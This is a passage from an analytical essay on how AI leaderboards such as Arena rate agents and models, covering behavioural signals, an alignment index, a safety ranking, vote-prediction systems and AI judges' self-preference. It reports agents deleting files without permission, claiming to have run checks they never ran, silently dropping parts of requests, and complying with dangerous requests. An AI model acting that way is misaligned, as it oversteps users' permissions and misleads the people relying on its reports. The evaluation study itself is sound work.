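B's steerability is 27 points higher because B gets easy things wrong. With four equally weighted signals, that difference would add almost 7 points to B's net improvement relative to A's, more than the 5-point gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in October. More sessions would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't remove the bias. The numbers for A and B are invented, so they don't show how large the bias is on the real leaderboard, but Arena's estimator doesn't correct for it.

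Approval clicks may have a similar problem. Arena asks for feedback when a task is complete, but not everyone stays to give it. Suppose two agents each satisfy 700 of 1,000 users, and 10% of satisfied users click "approve". If 20% of the faster agent's dissatisfied users click "disapprove", it gets 70 approvals and 60 disapprovals, or 54% approval. The slower agent's dissatisfied users more often leave before it finishes, so only 10% of them click, and it gets 70 approvals and 30 disapprovals, or 70% approval. The coding leader's median task takes an hour and some rivals finish in under ten minutes, so waiting times differ enough for this to matter.

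Bash reliability can also be measured only in sessions with bash commands, and the version that counts retries applies only after an error. A model that avoids simple errors will mostly have difficult ones to recover from.

Arena sometimes switches to another model during a session if the current one is likely to fail and leave the session broken. Crediting the whole session to the original model would give it credit for the second model's work, while excluding such sessions would leave out some of the original model's failures. A cautious rule would attribute the session to the original model and count the switch as a failure.

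Experimenters usually avoid this problem by defining groups with information from before the random assignment. For example, when *Selling in the Wild* (2026), a field study of sales agents on 100 websites, compares agents with human staff, it includes only visitors whose first session began while staff were on duty. The agent a visitor will meet can't affect when that visitor arrives, so the groups remain comparable.

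Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) argue in *Knowing When to Intervene* that randomising whole sessions doesn't fully answer questions about events inside them. They therefore randomise again at each decision. Whenever an agent proposes to use a tool, a virtual coin toss determines whether a reviewer checks the proposal first. The type of tool use is recorded before the toss, so the researchers can compare types fairly. In simulated customer service, they estimated that review raised success rates for several kinds of order handling.

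Arena could use this design for steerability by picking a new model at random after each correction. Every model would then repair the same mix of mistakes. But the signal would measure how well a model repairs any model's mistakes, which is slightly different from how well it repairs its own. Users might also dislike switching agents halfway through a job.

Counting all sessions would be simpler. A session would count as a success if the user made no correction or if the agent's fix worked. In the example, A would score 95% and B 93%, which is the right order. This version would no longer isolate the ability to respond to corrections, but it would keep the benefit of random assignment. It would still require a way to tell satisfied users from dissatisfied users who left without complaining.

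### Weights, manners and labels

Equal weighting is still a judgment about what matters, because it gives recovery from a mistyped command the same importance as finishing the job. An accountant who sees only the final spreadsheet might give bash reliability no weight.

Giving signals equal weights also doesn't give them equal influence. If models' completion rates range over 20 points and their bash scores over 2, completion will decide nearly all of the order. Task completion is a percentage, but error recovery is counted in commands, so Arena has to convert that count before averaging. A conversion that stretches small differences gives recovery more influence. Arena has a stake in these choices because it offers Max, a service that routes jobs among models, and promotes it by its performance in Agent Arena.

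The signals based on users' reactions can also reward an agent's manner. A cheerful summary of mediocre work may get more praise than a blunt account of good work. Steerability favours obedience, even when the user is wrong. If someone asks an agent to undo a necessary security check, the best response may be to object, but the user may reject that response, which would then count as a failure. According to Arena, corrected agents sounded firm 26% of the time, but they declined to make the change only 2.7% of the time and argued that the user was wrong 1.4% of the time.

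Users can also approve work with faults they haven't noticed. When a request had several parts, agents covered all of them 58% of the time, left one incomplete 34% of the time and dropped one without saying so 8% of the time. An agent that admits to leaving something out may get a "disapprove" that a less honest agent avoids.

Some behavioural measures reflect the equipment more than the agent. *CogArena* (2026), which puts agents through psychology experiments, notes that their response times measure how fast a company serves the model, not how the model makes decisions. Arena tries to avoid this problem by excluding bash errors that the environment caused, but someone or something must identify the cause of each error.

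With more than 100,000 sessions a week, software must do most of this labelling, and language models probably do part of it. Random labelling errors are fairly harmless. If a labeller gets 10% of outcomes wrong in both directions, every gap between models shrinks by a fifth, but their order stays the same. Errors that favour certain models are more serious. In September 2026, Arena reported that AI judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do. A labeller has little opportunity to favour a model when it only decides whether a user's message is a complaint, since the user wrote the message. It has more opportunity when it decides whether the agent or the environment caused an error. Arena could check for this bias by having people relabel a random sample and comparing the labeller's error rates across models.

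### Agreement between signals

Twelve of the top 15 models on the *Coding Index* are also among the top 15 for task completion. Some agreement is inevitable, because task completion makes up a quarter of the index.

The other signals still affect the order of the top models. Claude Fable 5.2 leads Claude Opus 5.5 (Max) by 107 points on the index but by only 4 on task completion, where Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Max) is ahead of both. If the index is a plain average of four signals on the same scale, Fable must lead Opus by an average of about 141 points on the other three. By contrast, Meta's Muse Wonder Full (Max) ranks higher on task completion (10th) than on the index (18th).

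Such disagreement may mean that the signals measure different abilities, which would be a good reason to use several. It may also come from selection or poor labelling. The signals alone can't show which explanation is right.

Arena's web-development leaderboard, which uses votes, provides a little outside support for the *Coding Index*. Claude Fable 5.2 led both, and Gemini 4 Carbon came fourth on the web-development leaderboard and seventh on the index. But both rely on visitors to the same site, who could be making similar mistakes in each.

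A more convincing check would use independent evidence of whether the work was correct. Experts could inspect the finished work from a random sample of sessions, or run tests on the code, without knowing which model produced it. If bash reliability did not help predict correctness once task completion was known, there would be little reason to give it a quarter of the weight. Arena does not report such a check in its launch post.

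### The Arena Alignment Index

On 8 October 2026, Arena launched a second ranking from Agent Mode sessions, which looks for faults that satisfied users may miss. The Arena Alignment Index covers 27 models and 90,000 sessions, and uses three signals:

- unauthorised action, when the agent goes beyond the user's request or permissions
- false attribution, when it attributes something to the user that the evidence contradicts
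- deceptive completion, when it claims to have finished a task that it hasn't

GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest-scoring models. Arena found that alignment was improving from one generation to the next. The agents' failures included deleting files without permission and claiming to have run checks they had never run.

An agent can commit any of these faults in any session, whether or not the user says anything. If Arena counts them over all sessions, the index avoids the selection problem that affects steerability. It can still favour agents that attempt little, because they have few chances to exceed their permissions, so it is best read alongside task completion.

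Rare faults also take a lot of data to compare. With 90,000 sessions among 27 models, each model has about 3,300. If a model shows a fault in 1% of its sessions, that rate has a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so it would be hard to distinguish from a rate of 1.4%. Labelling errors also matter more when faults are rare. If a labeller wrongly flags 1% of the sessions without the fault, about half of the faults it reports for that model will be false alarms.

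In December, Arena added a safety ranking that replaces live sessions with a fixed set of requests, so that models can be compared exactly. Arena selected 735 dangerous requests, involving cyberattacks, fraud and invasion of privacy, from 180,000 real conversations. It ran each request five times on each of 15 open-weight models, in a sandbox with no internet connection, and other models judged whether the agent had helped. On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs, with rates ranging from 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash.

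Every model got the same requests, so no model could influence which ones counted towards its score. Across repeated runs, MiniMax M3.1 Flash complied at least once with 68.3% of the requests. If its compliance had been pure chance on every run, the figure would have been about 95%, so it must have refused some requests consistently. A single attempt at each request would not have revealed this. The drawback of this design is that no user could rephrase a request or argue with a refusal.

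In the same test, agents that began by using a tool complied 26.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% for those that began with text. An agent that has already decided to refuse is likely to start by explaining why, so the refusal may cause the text, and making agents write first might not make them safer. Randomly requiring some runs to begin with text would test whether it does, in the way that Sawarni and colleagues randomise reviews.

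### Arenas that keep the vote

Other researchers still use battles to compare agents, but collect behavioural data alongside the votes. *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform where two anonymous agents operate matching cloud computers and a person chooses the better result. The platform also records whether the work was correct and how the agents behaved. *CoArena* (2026) also uses blind votes between two runs of the same task, and allows a team of cooperating agents to compete as a single entrant.

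Wang and colleagues collected 2,201 votes on 12 agents, and the resulting ranking was very different from the one on fixed benchmarks. Some of the difference may be noise, since each agent took part in only about 370 battles, so its rating has a margin of error of roughly 35 points. But the votes also covered vague and open-ended requests, which benchmarks with set answers tend to leave out.

They found that correctness influenced votes most. This supports judging agents by people's reactions, at least for tasks where a voter can see whether the computer did what they asked. Voters also preferred agents that corrected their own mistakes and interacted well with the user, even when the agents completed a similar share of the work. Agent Arena's signals for recovery and steerability therefore cover behaviour that people care about. But a voter who rewards a visible repair may rate an agent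 that breaks and fixes something above one that never broke it. The steerability signal can lead to the same error.

Collecting votes on agents is slow and expensive. The median coding task on Arena with Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) costs $33 and takes an hour, and a battle would need a second agent to do the same job and a person to examine both results. That limits how many votes a site can collect, whereas Agent Mode produces traces from work that people wanted done anyway. Arena could check its signals with a small number of paired runs. If the agent with the better signals also won most of the blind votes, and expert reviewers found its work correct more often, Arena would have good reason to trust the signals in sessions without votes.

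## Predicting votes from prompts and responses

Arena records the prompt and answers from each battle as well as the vote. An ordinary rating uses only the votes, so its forecast for two models is the same whether the user wants a mathematical proof or a limerick. Researchers at Arena have built two systems that also use the text. Prompt-to-Leaderboard predicts votes from the prompt alone, while AutoEval predicts them from the prompt and the answers.

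Prompt-to-Leaderboard comes closest to a direct test of whether richer data predicts AI battles better than ratings do. Its developers compared it with a Bradley–Terry rating on the same held-out votes, avoiding the weak Elo baseline used in the battle royale studies. It also forecasts each vote before either model has answered.

### A rating for each prompt

Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, trained a language model to read a prompt and output a Bradley–Terry strength for every model on the list. If θ_i(z) is the strength of model i on prompt z, then

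P(i beats j on prompt z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_i(z) − θ_j(z))))

If the strengths were the same for every prompt, this would be the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

The researchers started with small open-weight models of 135 million to 7 billion parameters. They replaced the final layer, which normally predicts the next piece of text, with one that outputs a number for each ranked model. They trained the whole network to minimise log loss on up to 1.5 million Arena votes covering 130 models.

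The usual alternative is a separate ranking for each topic, which needs far more votes. Only 0.6% of Arena's prompts concerned SQL, a language for querying databases. Frick and colleagues estimate that a stable SQL ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 SQL votes, which would mean collecting around a million votes overall. Their system can also learn about SQL from votes on similar programming questions.

One version uses "both are bad" votes too. It adds an imaginary bad model with a strength of zero and sets

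P(both bad) = 1 / (1 + π_A + π_B)

where π is e to the power of a model's strength on that prompt. If both models have a π of 4.5, the predicted chance of a "both are bad" vote is 10%. If both have a π of 1, it is 33%. This gives the strengths a fixed zero point, which ordinary ratings lack, so a high number means that voters tend to find the answers acceptable as well as better than a rival's.

### The held-out test

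Frick and colleagues tested the system on 41,507 held-out votes among 34 frequently used models. They compared its log loss with that of a single global rating and that of a forecast that gave every outcome the same probability. The best version improved on the global rating by several times as much as the global rating improved on the equal-probability forecast. Predictions also improved with more training votes and, generally, with larger networks.

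Such a gain can come from differences between prompts. Suppose model A beats B on 70% of mathematics prompts, B beats A on 70% of fiction prompts, and the two kinds are equally common. A global rating gives each model a 50% chance on every prompt, for a log loss of 0.693. A system that identifies the kind of prompt can give the stronger model for that kind a 70% chance, which lowers the log loss to 0.611. The same variation between prompts can also produce cycles in pooled votes.

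The gain may be smaller than it sounds, because a global rating predicts votes only slightly better than a coin toss. In Tang and colleagues' test on Arena votes, Elo's log loss was only 0.032 below a coin toss's, even though their list included many weak models whose results are easy to predict. Frick and colleagues also drew their training and test votes from the same mix of prompts, so the result doesn't show how accurate the forecasts would be if users' requests changed.

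The system can also rank models for a set of prompts, such as one company's past requests. It predicts each pair's win rate on every prompt, averages those rates, and fits one Bradley–Terry model to the averages. Averaging the rating gaps would give a different result. If models A and B are level on one prompt and A leads by 400 points on another, the average gap is 200 points, but A's average chance of winning is 70.5%, which corresponds to a lead of 151 points.

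In tests on Chinese and mathematics prompts, 100 to 250 prompts were enough for the combined ranking to come close to one based on thousands of votes. Both categories are large, so the network was trained on plenty of examples of each. The result is weaker evidence for narrow topics such as joining SQL tables, where users most need the help.

### Choosing which model answers

Frick and colleagues built a router that sends each prompt to whichever of several models has the highest predicted strength on it, and entered the router on Chatbot Arena as if it were a single model. This is a stronger test than predicting held-out votes because people voted on new answers after the researchers had finalized the system.

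Four versions of the router, choosing among 34 models, collected 8,616 votes in January 2025. All four scored higher than Gemini-exp-1206, the strongest single model they could choose, which had 1364 points. The best version scored 1389 and ranked first on the leaderboard. The largest version, which did not score highest, tended to send mathematics to OpenAI's o1 and creative writing to Gemini.

A 25-point lead means winning about 54% of battles. If the four versions of the router had about 2,150 votes each, each rating had a margin of error of about 15 points. Picking the highest-rated of four equally good versions would add about 8 points by luck, and the researchers attributed the winning version's unusually high score to chance. The direction of the result is more certain than its size because all four versions came out ahead.

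The router can also work within a budget by choosing the mixture of models that has the highest predicted win rate without exceeding a set average cost. Suppose a cheap model costs 1 cent per prompt and wins half its battles, while a better one costs 5 cents and wins 60%. With a budget of 3 cents per prompt, the router would use each model half the time and win 55% of its battles. Frick and colleagues proved that the router with the highest win rate also has the highest rating if the Bradley–Terry model holds on each prompt. If preferences on a single prompt form cycles, the router with the highest win rate can differ from the one with the highest rating.

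Arena has since turned routing into a product, Max, based on more than 5 million votes. In October 2026, Arena announced a version for agents that it says matches the best models at 37% lower cost.

### Ratings before the votes arrive

Prompt-to-Leaderboard has one output for each model it was trained on, so it cannot rate a new model on the day of its release. AutoEval, which Arena launched on 30 July 2026, avoids this limitation by scoring answers instead of models. It is built around a reward model that Arena trained on millions of votes.

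To rate a new model, Arena takes prompts and answers from real battles and has the new model answer the same prompts. The reward model scores the new answer and the recorded rival answer, and the difference becomes a fractional vote:

vote for the new model = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of new answer − score of rival answer)))

A score difference of 0.5 counts as 62% of a win. Arena then adds these fractional votes to the human votes on other models and calculates a rating in the usual way. The process takes less than an hour. The leaderboard labels the result "AutoEval" until enough people have voted on the model.

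Arena says its reward model predicts votes on text 8–10% more accurately than general-purpose models acting as judges. The judges were GPT-5 and two Gemini 3 models. Newer models were available by the launch, so the advantage over current models may differ.

For the main test, Arena trained a reward model on data through April 2026, then compared AutoEval scores with live scores for all models released after that date. The rank correlation was above 0.98, and most AutoEval scores fell well within the live scores' confidence intervals.

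This is a sound way to choose a test set because the reward model couldn't have learned from votes on models that didn't exist yet, and including every new model meant Arena couldn't pick favourable cases. But the test covers at most three months if Arena ran it before the launch. Arena warns that users' preferences drift and that differences between models are becoming subtler, so a reward model needs regular retraining to stay accurate.

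### Correlation and the order at the top

A rank correlation of 0.98 is high, but it describes the whole list. When a list runs from very good models to poor ones, a method can get most of the order right without being able to distinguish between the top models.

Suppose 40 models have known ratings. The top ten are evenly spaced over 15 points, and the other 30 follow at intervals of 10 points. A method estimates each rating with an independent random error whose standard deviation is 10 points. Because the whole list spans 315 points, the ordinary correlation between true and estimated ratings is about 0.995, and the rank correlation is still between 0.98 and 0.99.

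However, the method ranks the top ten models poorly. Neighbouring models in this group are less than 2 points apart, so the method puts them in the wrong order about 45% of the time. The best model comes first only about a quarter of the time, and even the tenth-best has a 14% chance of finishing above it. Within the top ten, the ordinary correlation is about 0.43.

Arena's test on pairs of models is therefore more informative than the correlation. Across more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the better of two models more than 90% of the time when their live scores were over 10 points apart, and every time when the gap was over 15. In the late-November top ten on the text leaderboard, only 16 of the 45 pairs are more than 10 points apart, so those figures don't apply to the other 29.

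Arena points out that models within 5 points of each other are also statistically indistinguishable in live voting. That is a fair defence, since neither method can reliably order such a pair with the usual number of votes. But more human votes reduce the random error in a live score, while if the reward model consistently overrates one model's writing style, scoring more of that model's answers will repeat the error.

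AutoEval is well suited to the job Arena suggests for it, shortlisting promising models before a full live evaluation. A company can find out in an hour whether its new model belongs near the top or 50 points lower, but it shouldn't use the score to announce that the model is first by 3 points.

### Prediction intervals for ratings from AI judges

An ordinary confidence interval on a rating from an AI judge can be misleadingly narrow, because it reflects only the uncertainty from which battles the judge happened to see. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026) instead estimates how far such ratings tend to be from those based on human votes. The study used eight open-weight judges and 55 models from a public set of Arena battles. Each judge graded two answers on six criteria, including helpfulness and factuality, and saw them in both orders.

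The researchers first recorded each judgment as a win, a loss or a tie. The resulting rankings had rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.98 with the human ranking, but the ratings were off by an average of 27 to 63 points. Much of this error came from a stretched scale, with strong models rated too high and weak ones too low. Stretching doesn't change the order of the models, so it doesn't affect the rank correlation, but it makes the predicted win rates too extreme. If a true gap of 100 points becomes 150, the stronger model's predicted win rate rises from 64% to 70%.

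The scale stretches because a judge that consistently gives one answer 8.1 and the other 8.0 produces the same string of wins as one that gives them 8 and 2. Kargi and Salinas kept this information by turning the difference in grades, s, into a fractional win:

win for A = 1 / (1 + e^(−βs))

They chose β so that the fractions matched human votes, leaving out all human votes on the model they were rating. For one judge, Qwen3.5-27B, β was 0.60, so a lead of half a grade counts as 57% of a win and a lead of three grades as 86%. The average error across the eight judges fell from 45.9 points to 17.9. The table gives results for five of them.

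| Judge | Rank correlation, whole wins | Average error, whole wins | Average error, fractional wins | Typical width of 90% interval, fractional wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 0.976 | 55.9 | 15.7 | 78 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.968 | 27.5 | 16.7 | 78 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.967 | 46.0 | 13.6 | 74 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.943 | 63.4 | 17.1 | 78 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.868 | 43.9 | 24.5 | 133 |

With whole wins, the judge with the highest rank correlation had the second-largest error. Switching to fractional wins cut the errors by 39% to 73% but changed no judge's rank correlation by more than about 0.01.

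The intervals come from conformal prediction, which uses past errors to set a range for the next case. For each of the 27 models with both kinds of rating, the researchers divided the size of the judge's error by the standard error of the judge-based rating. For a 90% target, they took the 26th smallest ratio and multiplied it by the new model's standard error. If the ratio is 3.5 and the standard error is 11 points, the interval is the judge-based rating plus or minus 38.5 points.

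Kargi and Salinas repeatedly split the 55 models at random, setting the intervals on 27 and testing them on the other 28. With fractional wins, the intervals contained the human rating 92.1% to 96.4% of the time, depending on the judge. They were typically 74 to 143 points wide, compared with 132 to 261 for whole wins. Even a 74-point interval is nearly three times as wide as the 26-point gap across Arena's top ten. By the earlier rule for margins of error, adjusted to 90% confidence, an interval that wide is about as precise as a rating from 240 human votes.

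The guarantee assumes that new models resemble the ones used to set the intervals. A random split makes this roughly true, but a leaderboard always has to rate models newer than those it has data on, and judges may make new kinds of errors on a new generation. The guarantee also holds only on average across models, so the intervals could fail more often for the strongest ones. Kargi and Salinas recommend resetting the intervals when the prompts or the models change. Arena could give AutoEval scores similar intervals, since it already has both kinds of score for more than 40 models.

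### Adding a few human votes

A small number of human votes on the new model can correct a judge's bias directly. *AutoEval Done Right*, a 2025 conference paper that shares only a name with Arena's product, combines many AI labels with a small set of human ones and tests the approach on Chatbot Arena comparisons, among other data. The method rests on a technique called prediction-powered inference, which in its simplest form is

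estimate = judge's average on all battles + average of (human vote − judge's vote) on battles with both

Suppose a judge gives model A a win rate of 62% over 100,000 battles. People have voted on 1,000 of these battles, where A's win rate is 63% according to the judge and 57% according to the votes. The correction is −6 points, so the estimate for all 100,000 battles is 56%. If the 1,000 battles are a random sample, this estimate is unbiased however inaccurate the judge is.

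A bad judge limits how much precision AI votes can add. In Kargi and Salinas's data, judges and people chose the same answer in 72% to 78% of the battles where both picked a winner. A rough calculation for two equal models shows that, at 75% agreement, 1,000 human votes become at most about as precise as 1,330, however many AI votes are added. At 90% agreement, they could become as precise as nearly 2,800. But people often disagree with one another about two good answers, so even an ideal judge may not reach 90%.

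### AI judges and their own answers

A general-purpose model acting as a judge may have to grade its own answers. Arena found that AI judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do. This is a relative increase, so if people chose a model's answers in 40% of battles, the model would choose them in 68%.

Comparing AI judges with people accounts for the fact that a strong model's answers often deserve to win, but it doesn't completely separate favouritism from other differences between AI and human judgment. Kargi and Salinas's judges exaggerated the lead of strong models in general, so a strong model could choose its own answers more often than people do without favouring them for being its own.

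*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) deals with this by comparing AI judges with each other. Eight models answered medical questions and then ranked all eight answers. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did, with a 95% interval of 1.18 to 1.26. Every judge favoured itself, including some whose answers the panel ranked among the worst. Neither the quality of the answers nor their order explained the effect.

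Other experiments have found less self-preference. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that a judge may wrongly pick its own answer because the question is too hard for it, and might just as easily have picked another model's wrong answer. When they allowed for this on 37,448 queries, only 51% of the earlier findings of self-preference remained statistically significant. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) compared the average scores ten judges gave their own answers and those of others. Kimi K2.6 scored its own 1.09 points higher and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored its own 0.90 points lower, but the apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for confounding factors.

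The size of the bias depends on the judge, the task and the comparison, so other leaderboards can't use Arena's 70% as a correction. But even a modest bias would matter. If self-preference raised a model's win rate from 50% to 55%, its rating would rise by 35 points. The choice of judge can greatly affect results, whether or not self-preference is the cause. Kargi and Salinas report that on Arena-Hard, Gemini 2.5 ranks second with a win rate of 79.0% under one judge, but eighth with 49.1% under another.

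A leaderboard can reduce the problem by using judge models from several companies and never having a model grade its own answers. AutoEval's reward model doesn't compete on the leaderboard, so it can't favour its own answers. It could still favour a related model's style if Arena built it from a model in one of the ranked families.

### Mistakes that voters share

AutoEval makes ratings available sooner, a judge's corrected labels can make estimates from a few human votes more precise, and Prompt-to-Leaderboard can tailor a ranking to particular prompts. All three methods treat human votes as the correct answer, so if voters are fooled, a more accurate prediction will reproduce their mistake more closely.

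Suppose two answers differ on a point of fact, and 60% of voters choose the wrong one because it sounds more confident. A system that gives the wrong answer a 60% chance of winning has an expected log loss of 0.673, the best possible. A system that judges like an expert and gives the correct answer a 60% chance has an expected log loss of 0.754, which is worse than giving each answer a 50% chance. Training the second system on votes would push it towards the voters' mistake, yet improve its score on held-out votes. Learning voters' preference for long answers would also improve its score.

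Checking voters' judgments requires evidence other than their votes. Frick and colleagues provide some by also testing their router on LiveBench, a set of 1,000 questions with objectively correct answers. The largest version scored 59.3, more than any single model it could choose from. This suggests that votes contain information about which models get which kinds of question right. But this check relied on an answer key, which many Arena prompts don't have.

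Testing software can replace checking it against an answer key. In November 2026, Arena described a method in which AI agents evaluate an application by using it, so they might find a broken button that a voter never pressed. Arena reports that training a model on these evaluations alone raised its score by 50 Arena points. Because this gain is on Arena's own scale, a count of working features before and after training would be better evidence that the applications had improved.
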